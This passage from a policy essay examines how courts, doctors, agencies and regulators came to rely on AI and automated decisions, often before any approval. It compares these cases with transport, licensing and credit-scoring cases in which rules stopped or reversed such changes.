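Drafting and editing documents were the most common uses, followed by legal research, for which about half of the judges and law clerks used AI. These figures are higher than in the federal survey, though "documents" may include emails. One state judge who had lost a clerk to budget cuts now used AI tools to transcribe hearings and compare them with case law and statutes, and nobody had needed to propose replacing the clerk with software.

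Comparing this survey with its earlier rounds does not reliably show a trend, because the 2026 sample was about a quarter the size of the previous one, and answers about a court's use of AI differ from answers about its staff's use. ABA Journal's *Judged by an Algorithm* reports that in 2024 fewer than 10 percent of courts were using generative AI or planned to within a year. LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025) reports that in spring 2025, 17 percent of 443 respondents said their court was using it.

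Judges also disagree about what is normal among their colleagues. Herbert Dixon, a retired judge in Washington, told the ABA Journal that judges "already routinely" use AI to draft administrative orders and opinions. Thirteen judges whom researchers interviewed in late 2025 described more cautious habits. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that several treated AI like an intern and gave it only questions whose answers they broadly knew. These thirteen were early adopters, so their answers are weak evidence of how common the habit is. Limiting AI to such questions is a sensible way to catch errors, but it requires the judge to have learnt the answer some other way.

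### Two rulings withdrawn in 2025

Two federal judges withdrew rulings in the summer of 2025 because of errors that AI had introduced. In both cases, lawyers in the lawsuit noticed the errors.

Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, ruled on 30 June in a securities lawsuit against the company CorMedix. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyers complained to him, according to a letter from Senator Charles Grassley (2025), that the opinion contained quotations that did not appear in its sources, including statements the defendants had never made, and that it misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Neals (2025) explained that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. Both his chambers and the student's law school banned this, but he had told staff about the chambers' ban only orally.

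On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools. He replaced the order three days later. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant". He did not mention any rule against using it.

Both judges described the rulings as early drafts that had been put on the public record by mistake, before the usual checks, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that both had signed them. By the judges' own accounts, the problem began with finding information in the New Jersey case and with drafting in the Mississippi case. Neither judge suggested that AI had decided the outcome, and no public evidence contradicts them. The two cases do show that a federal judge can sign a ruling whose sources nobody at the court has checked.

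Neals now has a written ban. Wingate requires a second clerk to review every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached. These measures should catch invented cases but are less likely to catch a draft that cites real cases and favours one side too heavily. Neals also conceded that ordinary research tools now have AI built in "in a manner that is unavoidable", and that his chambers' citation checker uses it. His policy therefore has to distinguish drafting with AI from using a database that contains AI, and that distinction will get harder to maintain as databases begin to generate memos.

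The public learnt the cause only because a senator asked. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told him that it knew of incidents involving AI in court filings "anecdotally" but did not track them nationally. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps the best-known list of court decisions in cases where AI produced invented material. It had 808 American cases by March 2026, according to the D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First*. A case reaches the list only if someone noticed the invention and a court wrote about it. As models invent fewer citations, the list could stop growing while judges and lawyers rely on AI more.

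### The rules that came afterwards

The Administrative Office sent interim guidance to all federal courts on 31 July 2025, after lawyers had found the errors in both rulings. The guidance, which is advisory, "cautions against" delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases, and recommends that users verify everything AI produces. It is also meant to allow experiments with AI.

Fourteen months later the federal courts were still working on more permanent rules. Sidney Thomas, the appeals judge who leads their AI task force, said it had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. The courts have never published the July 2025 guidance, and outsiders know its content mainly from the letter to Grassley. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains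 Steam, Training Lags* (2026) reports that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy.

According to California Courts' *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025), the state's model court policy of February 2025 makes users responsible for checking and correcting AI output, and requires a label on work for the public if AI generated a substantial part of it. New York's courts adopted their first AI policy on 10 October 2025, after eighteen months of preparation described in Ballard's *A Code of Artificial Conduct*. It limits judges and staff to approved AI products. At least four other states had adopted similar rules within the previous year, according to The Law Reporters' *New York State Courts Issue AI Use Policy for Judges and Staff* (2025).

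New York's list of approved tools does more than ratify existing practice. If staff obey it, it rules out the public chatbots that most people in the state-court survey were using. But these policies came after the practice had begun, and the federal guidance leaves the use of AI for finding information and drafting largely to each judge. The courts never asked beforehand whether judges should research and draft with AI at all.

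The High Court of Kerala, in India, issued a policy in July 2025 that bans the state's lower courts from using generative AI for decisions or legal reasoning. The policy allows it for translation and administration if someone checks the result, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). As written, the policy excludes much of what American judges call research. According to the same book, the EU's AI Act treats software that helps judges research or apply the law as high-risk, but the duties attached to that label do not start until December 2027.

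### Permission first in England

In England and Wales, the authorities approved AI tools before most judges had them. The justice minister Sarah Sackman told Parliament that the government bought 300 Microsoft Copilot licences for senior judges in July 2025 (*Courts*, 2025). The judiciary updated its guidance that October. A year later it issued a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which says AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making".

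Immigration judges have official approval to prepare hearings and write decisions with a restricted version of Copilot, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. They face a record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, nearly double the figure a year before. Training materials encourage them to use Copilot to summarise the evidence, list the issues in dispute and put that list into a template for the decision. Copilot can also check a finished decision for arguments the judge left out, but judges may not use it for analysis.

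The courts service says the tool mainly transcribes what judges dictate and plays no part in weighing evidence. That may be accurate, but choosing the issues is a large part of deciding an asylum case. If the software leaves out a reason someone fears returning home, a judge who works from its list of issues may never consider it. The check for omissions could also catch points a tired judge would have missed. Nobody has published figures on how often either happens, or on how many appeals succeed with and without the tool.

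### China's planned "smart courts"

Chinese courts have computerised under official five-year plans since 2013, and their adoption of AI has also been officially directed. In *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Supreme People's Court told courts to build a working system of AI support by 2025 and extend it to the "whole process" by 2030. The plan covers reviewing evidence, recommending similar cases, generating legal documents and warning when a judgment departs from the usual standard. Under Article 5, AI may not decide in place of a judge, however far the technology advances, and every judge may refuse to use it.

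Shenzhen's courts have gone furthest, and began using an AI system to assist with trials on 28 June 2024. By June 2026 it had assisted in more than 600,000 cases, according to *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), published by the business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai). The system covers civil, administrative and criminal cases from start to finish. By September, 23 courts in 11 provinces were testing it through the national case-handling platform, according to 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026).

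The average Shenzhen judge handled 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than in 2024, according to *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026). With about 250 working days in a year, that is an increase from about two cases a day to three. Courts elsewhere report similar time savings. In Suzhou, 655 judges used a "judicial assistant" in 132,000 cases and in most of them spent about half as long reading files and drafting, according to China Daily's *IT enhances accuracy, convenience in Chinese courts*.

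These numbers come from the courts that run the systems. They measure speed, and a change of 50 percent in one year may also reflect simpler cases or pressure to close them. Nobody has reported how often Shenzhen's judges alter the system's drafts, or whether each side's share of wins has changed. Without such figures, 744 cases a year could mean that AI has freed judges from paperwork and given them more time to think, or that they sign whatever the system drafts. The American surveys do not measure outcomes either.

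China's top judge, Zhang Jun, repeated in March 2026 that AI must stay "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). In November his court was consulting on more detailed rules for AI-assisted trials while the pilots continued. According to the court's account of the consultation meetings, *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026), the rules should fill gaps and keep later trials orderly. One participant asked for a separate chapter for the prohibitions, and another saw a new problem in how courts would train young judges.

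So even where the state authorised the overall direction in advance, the detailed limits are arriving after hundreds of thousands of cases. The process still differs from the American one, because China's leaders chose a larger role for AI in the courts and could choose a smaller one. But a ban on AI decisions will not reveal whether Shenzhen's judges are ceasing to exercise their own judgment, because a judge who approves a draft without reading it has formally obeyed Article 5.

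### The robot judges that do not exist

Popular accounts often claim much more than the records support. In *What Happens When “Your Honor” Is a Robot?*, Mystal (2026) writes that Estonia uses AI judges for small claims and that China's government says AI decides millions of cases a year.

The story that Estonia was developing an AI judge goes back to a 2019 article in *Wired*. Estonia's Ministry of Justice called that article misleading in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) and wrote that no such project, "or even an ambition", had existed in the public sector. *Robot judge*, a summary of a later article by the law firm Ellex, also says that no AI judges are in use there.

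The ministry did plan to automate the order for payment, a simple procedure for collecting debts that accounts for about half of Estonia's civil cases. Court officials handle it in a single department, with software that already tracks the deadlines and generates and sends all the documents. Automating a procedure like this could settle many cases without anything resembling a judge, and it would attract much less attention than a robot judge.

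China's official documents describe AI taking part in court cases but forbid it to decide them. This is good evidence that the government does not claim to have replaced its judges, but weaker evidence of how courts use AI in practice, for example when a court in Shenzhen is busy.

### Doctors and the limits of device law

Doctors need less permission than judges. A doctor may consult a textbook, a colleague or a website, and is legally responsible for the result. Doctors began using chatbots under the same arrangement, without any change to medical licensing.

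In the American Medical Association's survey of nearly 1,200 physicians, 66 percent used some form of AI in 2024, up from 38 percent a year earlier. Much of this use was for paperwork, with about a fifth of physicians using AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes. Twelve percent used it for help with diagnosis. In Britain, Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 general practitioners in 2024. One in five had used generative AI in clinical practice, and 28 percent of those, or about 6 percent of all respondents, had asked it to suggest possible diagnoses. A list of suggestions gives a doctor information, but a doctor who takes the first item has let the software settle the diagnosis. Both surveys are old for this technology. OpenEvidence, whose chatbot answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, said in 2025 that more than 40 percent of American physicians used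 it daily. The company's own figure doesn't show what the doctors did with the answers.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, which can include software. But in 2016, Congress exempted software that supports a clinician's decision if it meets four conditions.

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or published studies.
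- It gives its recommendations to a health professional and not to a patient.
- It is meant to let the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so not rely primarily on it.

A program that reads a CT scan fails the first condition and needs FDA review, but one that reads a doctor's typed notes, suggests three diseases and cites a study for each can meet all four. General chatbots may fall outside device law for a different reason. Whether a product counts as a device depends on what its developer intends it for, and the developers of general chatbots do not sell them as diagnostic tools.

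In 2022 the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly, so software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment, instead of a list of options, usually counted as a device. In January 2026 the agency said it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Doctors were already using AI tools widely by then, so the approval partly followed the practice, although the FDA made the change openly.

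The fourth condition is the most important, and it is based on the belief that doctors will judge a recommendation for themselves if they can see the reasons for it. The experiment with dermatologists gives reason to doubt this, since many of them gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the software's wrong one. A developer can satisfy the exemption by showing the basis for each answer, and nobody has to check whether doctors read it.

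American doctors still issue the decision in all these uses except Utah's pilots, for which the state first gave permission for software to prescribe. Surveys of doctors measure how many use AI and for what, but not whether it changed the care patients received.

### Officials who draft with AI

The documented cases in government are fewer, and most come from journalists or public contracts. They show more extensive use of AI for drafting than the surveys of federal judges do.

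In 2024 Nevada approved a contract with Google for software that would draft decisions on unemployment benefit appeals from hearing transcripts. A human referee would review each draft. State officials wanted to clear a backlog, and they expected some decisions to take minutes instead of hours. In this case an authority approved the tool before it spread. But because each draft includes an outcome, only the referee's review keeps the software from deciding the appeal.

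In 2025 ProPublica obtained the code of an AI tool designed to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. A software engineer working for the administration's cost-cutting team had written it. The tool read only about the first 2,500 words of each contract and misjudged the value of many, in some cases valuing a $35,000 contract at $34 million. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The department said its staff reviewed them before cancelling any, and ProPublica could not establish how many cancellations resulted from the tool's advice.

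ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and had already used it to draft an unpublished aviation rule. A presenter had told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing. American law requires agencies to explain their rules and consider public comments, but it does not require a human to write the first draft, so the department did not need approval from outside the executive branch to use Gemini for drafting.

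A White House memorandum of April 2025 sets a general policy for federal agencies, with minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, train its operators, and give the people affected a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and an agency's own chief AI officer can grant waivers.

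Like the FDA's fourth condition, this policy depends on how heavily a person relies on the software. A referee who reads the transcript and rewrites the software's draft has made the decision, but if the referee only corrects the spelling, the software was plainly a principal basis for the decision. The case files would look nearly the same either way, and neither the surveys nor the incident lists record how much of a draft an official changed.

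## Comparison cases: where approval rules stopped or reversed a change

Most of the institutions described so far attracted historians, plaintiffs or journalists because they had changed. A fair test of gatekeeping also needs cases in which a rule stopped or reversed a change, at least for a time. The clearest cases come from transport, where an empty seat makes it obvious that a person has been removed.

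### Two pilots in the cockpit

EU rules require at least two pilots on large commercial aeroplanes. Long flights often carry three or four so that some can rest. The industry wanted to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, so that two pilots could cover some of those flights, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*.

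EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, commissioned a study of letting one pilot fly while the other rests. The study, which included surveys, workshops and simulator experiments, concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe, with current cockpits, as having two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot might fall ill or doze off unnoticed, nobody would cross-check that pilot's actions, and a colleague woken in an emergency would need time to become alert. EASA redirected its rulemaking to better cockpit technology for two-pilot crews. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reported that the agency also postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030.

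Pilots' unions claim much of the credit. *RCO Update* (Francis 2025), an article for the largest of them, describes a campaign that began in June 2023 and won letters of support from 190 members of the US House and 35 senators. The union's president recalled talk of an Airbus A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026. A union has reason to exaggerate its influence, and EASA based its decision on safety evidence. But the burden of proof also mattered, because the rule already required two pilots. The industry had to show that one was safe enough, so a lack of evidence counted against the change.

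The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was more permissive with a small business jet, the Cessna Citation, and later regretted it. Some versions need two pilots by law, but in 1984 the FAA began granting exemptions that let one pilot fly them. It granted them first to Cessna and eventually to training companies, which could train a pilot and sign the pilot's logbook. The companies then had no further involvement with the pilot, who might not know if the exemption had lapsed.

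According to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), a review begun in 2024 found incomplete records, training in the wrong equipment and falsified checks. In one category of training provider, 13 of the 14 exemption holders lost their exemption or failed to get it extended. Over 18 years, the two-pilot jets flown by one person had about twice the accident rate of similar Cessnas designed for a single pilot. The rate is per aircraft, not per hour flown, so differences in use could explain part of the gap.

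The FAA announced in September 2026 that it would end the exemptions. Daleo (2026) reported in *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* that, within a month, the agency's administrator was open to a new way to allow single-pilot flying again, through approved modifications to the aircraft. The two-pilot rule returned, but only after four decades of exemptions that the agency had stopped supervising closely.

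### From five people on a freight train to two

American trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two in the 1990s. In *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, attributed the decline to new technology and noted that no regulation had specifically covered minimum crew size. Railroads could start running trains with one person on board without notifying the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), according to METRO Magazine.

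In July 2013 a train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. The FRA proposed a two-person minimum in 2016. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, saying its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe, and also tried to block state crew laws. Another appeals court threw out the withdrawal in 2021. The FRA then proposed a new rule. More than 98.5 percent of the roughly 13,500 comments supported the rule, and the FRA adopted it in April 2024.

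The rule sets two crew members as the default. Smaller railroads may run trains with one person if they notify the FRA and follow certain safety rules, but they need its permission to start carrying hazardous materials that way. The largest railroads must apply for permission to use one-person crews and submit a risk assessment. The public then has 60 days to comment, and the FRA approves the plan only if it is "as safe or safer" than using two people. Approved railroads must report their safety data every year.

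Six railroads and two trade groups sued, and the country's largest rail union joined the case to defend the rule. The Eleventh Circuit upheld it in August 2026. In September 2025, a Republican congressman had introduced a bill to repeal it, according to Progressive Railroading's *GOP takes another whack at FRA's train-crew rule* (2025). First Coast Railroad has meanwhile asked the FRA for permission to use one-person crews, and the agency invited comments on the request in April 2026, according to PRIA's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026).

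This history allows a comparison of the same industry with and without an approval rule. Railroads cut three of the five crew jobs without any federal rule on crew size, but the largest railroads must now seek approval before cutting the fourth. The comparison is imperfect, since a second person may matter more to safety than a fifth, and a disaster had changed public opinion by the time of the rule. The rule also set its standard at the two-person crew railroads had already reached, so it left the earlier cuts in place and restricted the next one. Rinehart points out that European countries have moved to one-person crews, so technology was probably not what kept American railroads from doing the same.

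### Cruise loses its permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars and can suspend them without going to court. In August 2023, after a collision between a Cruise car and a fire engine, the DMV halved the 300-car fleet it had allowed Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to run in San Francisco, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023).

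On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car, which came to rest on top of them. Twenty-two days later the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023), though the company could still test cars with a safety driver. The DMV's main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED reported that Cruise had failed to disclose full details of the collision, but Cruise maintained that it had shared them promptly.

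Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024. Robodebt ran for about four years before a court ended it. The DMV acted much faster because Cruise needed a permit to operate and the DMV didn't have to prove its case to a judge first.

But the state had already authorised driverless taxis in general. Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept its permits and continued operating. California enforced safety conditions on Cruise without reversing the shift from human drivers to software.

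### A drone pilot without a surveyor's licence

Michael Jones wanted to use drone photographs to make maps for construction companies in North Carolina. The state board that licenses surveyors began investigating him in late 2018 and in June 2019 ordered him to stop, according to DroneXL (2024). Jones complied and added a website disclaimer that his maps were not meant to replace official surveys. State law defines surveying broadly enough to include "mapping, assembling, and interpreting" reliable measurements of land, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Photographer Fails in Appeal of Surveyor Licensing Law* (2024).

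Jones argued that a map is speech protected by the US Constitution. A federal appeals court ruled against him in May 2024, reasoning that the law regulated conduct rather than speech, according to Carolina Journal. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, according to Law360's *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Andrew Ritter*.

The licensing requirement kept a newcomer out for almost seven years, which is strong evidence that occupational rules can restrict new technology. It is weaker evidence that they preserve human judgment, because a licensed surveyor could presumably use the same drone and software and sign the map. Jones told the Institute for Justice (2024), the legal group that represented him, that he knew of no surveying company using drones as he did. If he was right, the rule mainly kept a new service off the market. The same group successfully defended a mapping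 company against similar charges in Mississippi in 2020, so licensing laws do not always have this effect.

### When a credit score is the decision

Rinehart counts seven American states that passed laws in the past year requiring human involvement in decisions on insurance coverage or payment. These laws are too new to show results. Cigna's doctors were already signing denials, apparently without opening the files, so the laws' effect depends largely on whether states check what the human reviewers do.

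European data protection law has gone further on this point. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Exceptions include explicit consent and contracts that require an automated decision. The obvious way around the ban is to have software recommend an outcome and a person approve it. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), considered a version of this workaround in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

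1. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, automatically calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan because of a poor score.
2. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. It described its methods in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. The data protection authority refused to intervene, and the applicant went to court in Wiesbaden.
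3. The Wiesbaden court asked the CJEU whether Article 22 covered the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out the conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. Only the first was in serious dispute.
4. SCHUFA argued that it had decided nothing, because the lender chose whether to grant the loan.
5. The CJEU looked at the score's influence instead. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".
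6. If only the lender's final act counted as a decision, the judges reasoned, companies could get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them. They held that the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU did not ban credit scores. The case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether German law provided a valid exemption, according to Michalsons.

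Under the judgment, a decision that is human in name only does not satisfy the law. Dutch grant officials who pressed a button to accept the computer's answer would probably have failed this test, unless another law allowed the arrangement. Hamburg's data protection commissioner soon discussed how the reasoning might apply to AI systems that prepare decisions for people, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

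Proving that a lender relies strongly on a score will often be difficult. The CJEU accepted the Wiesbaden court's description of what lenders did, so it did not have to say how an applicant could prove it. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 people with low scores. Its staff may be following the score, or they may have checked each file and found that most couldn't afford a loan. An applicant couldn't tell which from the refusal rate alone. A bank could also tell staff to approve a few more low scorers, which would weaken the statistical evidence without making anyone read the other files.

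In November 2025, less than two years after the judgment, the European Commission proposed moving away from the general ban and making automated decisions easier. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, opposed the change. By March 2026, a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, had dropped it, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. EDRi welcomed this, but the text was a negotiating draft, not final law.

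The EU did delay part of its separate AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include human oversight, were due to start in August 2026. Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed in May to postpone them, as Digital Policy Alert records, and the amendment took effect in July. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

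An elected legislature made this decision openly, so it is not practice-led change. But the decision gives companies and agencies at least sixteen more months to build high-risk AI into their work before the first duties apply. By then, the difficulty of removing the AI could become an argument for keeping it, as happened with guilty pleas.

### Utah's approval in stages

Utah has chosen to relax human approval step by step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can agree to temporarily adjust a rule for one company's product, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry.

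Utah's first prescribing pilot lets the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. After seven months, a physician was still authorising every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the software recommended. The company plans to check 10 percent of cases in the next phase.

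In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained that nobody had consulted it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every refill. The pilot continued, and the two bodies later set up a joint working group. Utah's medical board had less power over this change than North Carolina's surveying board had over Jones, because another part of the government could grant permission.

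On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot that goes further, since its software issues new prescriptions. The software treats adults with mild to moderate acne and can prescribe only approved treatments that patients apply to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages.

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
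- The software then issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. Accounts differ on whether this stage ends at the 500th patient or covers another 500.
- After that, a physician reviews a sample each week until the pilot ends in October 2027.

Members of the medical board helped develop this pilot, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked whether the pilot also needs federal approval, because a state can waive only its own rules.

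A hundred patients can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. Suppose the software has a fault that harms one patient in 1,000. The chance that it harms none of the first 100 is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent, and for the first 500 it is still 61 percent. Nolla's medical adviser said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If those cases resembled the ones in the pilot, such a fault should have appeared in about ten of them, though someone would have had to recognise it.

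Utah set a more demanding condition for Legion Health, another company that renews prescriptions. Physicians must agree with the software in more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Basing each stage on results seems better than basing it on a number of patients, but some of the agreement may come from automation bias unless physicians record their own decisions before seeing the software's.

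If the pilots proceed as planned, human approval before each prescription will disappear in small steps, much as human approval did in the Dutch grants office. Unlike the Dutch office, Utah published the steps in advance and can stop between them.

### Comparing the cases

The table applies the five questions for historical cases to fourteen examples. In the first seven, practice moved away from a rule or around it, although a court eventually ended Robodebt. In the next six, a rule stopped, limited or reversed a change. Utah's pilots come last because their outcome is not yet known.

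| Case | Was the rule unchanged or silent? | Authorised beforehand? | Small steps? | Did the decision-maker change? | What happened on examination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guilty pleas | Unchanged | No | Yes | Yes, from jurors to prosecutors | Supreme Court accepted the practice |
| German bargaining | Unchanged until 2009 | No | Yes | Partly, in bargained cases | Parliament accepted it, with conditions |
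| Dutch student grants | Officials stayed responsible until 1986 | Only separate steps | Yes | Yes, from officials to software | Legislature accepted it |
| MERS land records | Mostly silent | No | Yes | Little judgment was involved | Courts split, and the database survived |
| Robodebt | Unchanged | By a misled Cabinet committee | Partly | Yes, in most cases | Court case ended it |
| ICE detention software | Unchanged | Only within ICE | Yes | Probably | Judge intervened, but the practice reportedly returned |
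| Cigna denials | Unchanged | By the company only | Partly, as the list grew | Apparently, from doctors to a list | One state regulator doubted its legality |
| Two-pilot airliners | Unchanged | No | No | No | EASA postponed a decision |
| Freight crews | Silent until 2024 | No approval needed | Yes | Fewer people shared the work | Regulator set a minimum of two |
| Citation jets | Unchanged, with exemptions | Yes | Partly | One pilot replaced two | FAA ended the exemptions |
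| Cruise | Permit required | Yes | Partly, as the fleet grew | Yes, from drivers to software | DMV suspended the permits |
| Drone mapping | Unchanged | No | No | Board stopped the newcomer | Courts upheld the licence rule |
| SCHUFA scores | Unchanged | No ruling on the practice | Unclear | Apparently, from lenders to the score | CJEU applied Article 22 to the score |
| Utah prescribing | Temporarily relaxed | Yes | Yes, in published stages | Planned | Pilots continue |

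Authorities found it easiest to act when the change produced something visible, such as a missing crew member in a cockpit or a car on top of a pedestrian. When an official stops reading files, there is no comparable sign. But visibility alone isn't enough. Robodebt lasted for years even though people could see its letters, and Citations flew with one pilot even though anyone on board could see that the pilot was alone.

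It also helped when one party had to ask for permission and another could refuse. Cruise needed permits from the DMV, and a large railroad that wants one-person crews has to apply to the FRA. Nobody ever applied to replace jury trials with guilty pleas. ICE was easy to identify, but it approved its own changes to the detention software. The Citation exemptions show that even formal applications have a weakness, because training companies held the permission but no longer supervised the pilots who used it.

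Standing, the legal right to bring a case, separates the two groups less well. People harmed by Robodebt, ICE detention and improper foreclosures could all sue, and many did. Their cases brought repayments, settlements and new promises, but the effects didn't always last. In plea bargaining, both sides usually had reasons not to complain. Cruise's suspension didn't require a plaintiff. Lawsuits seem to help most when they supplement a regulator with the power to act, as when the rail union defended the crew rule.

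Rules about what influences a decision have a mixed record. SCHUFA is the best example of a court considering what determined a decision, not just who signed it. The German judge's duty to find the truth and the American rule on mortgage affidavits also required more than a signature, but both failed for years because hardly anyone checked compliance.

The rules that held most firmly in these cases govern who must be present or who may offer a service. Regulators can check that easily, but they learn little from it about who is exercising judgment. Two pilots may both rely on the autopilot, and a licensed surveyor may accept whatever map the software produces. A rule about influence over decisions comes closer to protecting judgment, but to enforce it regulators need evidence of how people reach decisions.

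Money and workload are a rival explanation to visibility. Airline pilots and train crews stood to lose jobs, so their unions fought for the rules. Judges and prosecutors saved time through plea bargaining, and Cigna's doctors could close cases faster by not reading them. In the latter two cases, the people best placed to defend the rule benefited from ignoring it. This explanation fits much of the table about as well as visibility does, and it may matter more.

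The table cannot show which explanation is right. It has only fourteen cases, chosen by hand, while the four factors (a visible event, an applicant who needs outside approval, someone with standing to sue, and a rule aimed at influence) can combine in sixteen ways. The cases suggest hypotheses about why rules hold, but they cannot be used to estimate how often rules hold.

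## How far the historical evidence applies to AI

No one approved the overall change when guilty pleas replaced most American jury trials, or when a computer took over Dutch student grants. Drawing conclusions about the future of AI from such cases requires several more steps.

1. Some institutions have changed fundamentally although no authority approved the change as a whole.
2. In some of them, the people whom the law names stopped making the real decisions.
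3. The pressures behind those changes also affect institutions that use AI.
4. Approval rules let AI settle a matter as long as a human formally issues the decision.
5. By the time an authority examines the practice, reversing it usually costs too much.
6. If this happens in enough institutions, people lose control of the institutions themselves.
7. Approval rules will therefore not prevent a gradual loss of human control.

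A few good cases are enough to show that such changes have happened (steps 1 and 2), and guilty pleas and student grants are good cases. Whether the rules allow for AI (step 4) depends on the rule. An American doctor can legally accept a chatbot's diagnosis, but a European credit agency may break data protection law even if a lender's employee signs the loan refusal. The claim about what "usually" happens with reversal (step 5) is weak because nobody has a representative sample of such cases to count. Courts never restored the jury trial, but Australia stopped Robodebt and repaid the money.

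The conclusion is also stronger than the earlier steps support. The failure of some rules shows that others can fail, but not that they will. Even the weaker conclusion that approval rules might not be enough depends on whether the old pressures are present again (step 3) and whether losing many separate decisions amounts to losing control (step 6).

### Pressures that carry over

Heavy caseloads pushed both the Middlesex judges and the Dutch grants office towards quicker methods. Courts and agencies are under the same pressure now, and AI may add to it by making lawsuits cheaper to file. The railways filled the Massachusetts civil courts with cases but offered judges no help with the extra work, whereas AI companies can sell tools both to the people filing cases and to the courts deciding them.

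Decision-makers still benefit from spending less time on each decision, as judges did from plea bargains and Cigna's doctors did from signing in batches. The Los Angeles debt assistant made students faster and more accurate, so the incentive to save time is now stronger and harder to object to.

Institutions could quickly come to depend on AI. The average Shenzhen judge handled about 50 percent more cases in 2025 than in 2024. If the courts switched off their AI system and judges went back to the old pace, the city would need about 50 percent more judges to handle the same number of cases. Some of the increase may have other causes, but if most of it comes from AI, officials there will soon be able to argue, as Chief Justice Burger did about guilty pleas, that they lack the resources to go back.

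Authorities have also begun to accept some uses of AI after the fact. The American federal courts issued guidance only after lawyers had found AI errors in two rulings, and the FDA relaxed its position on diagnostic software when many doctors were already using it.

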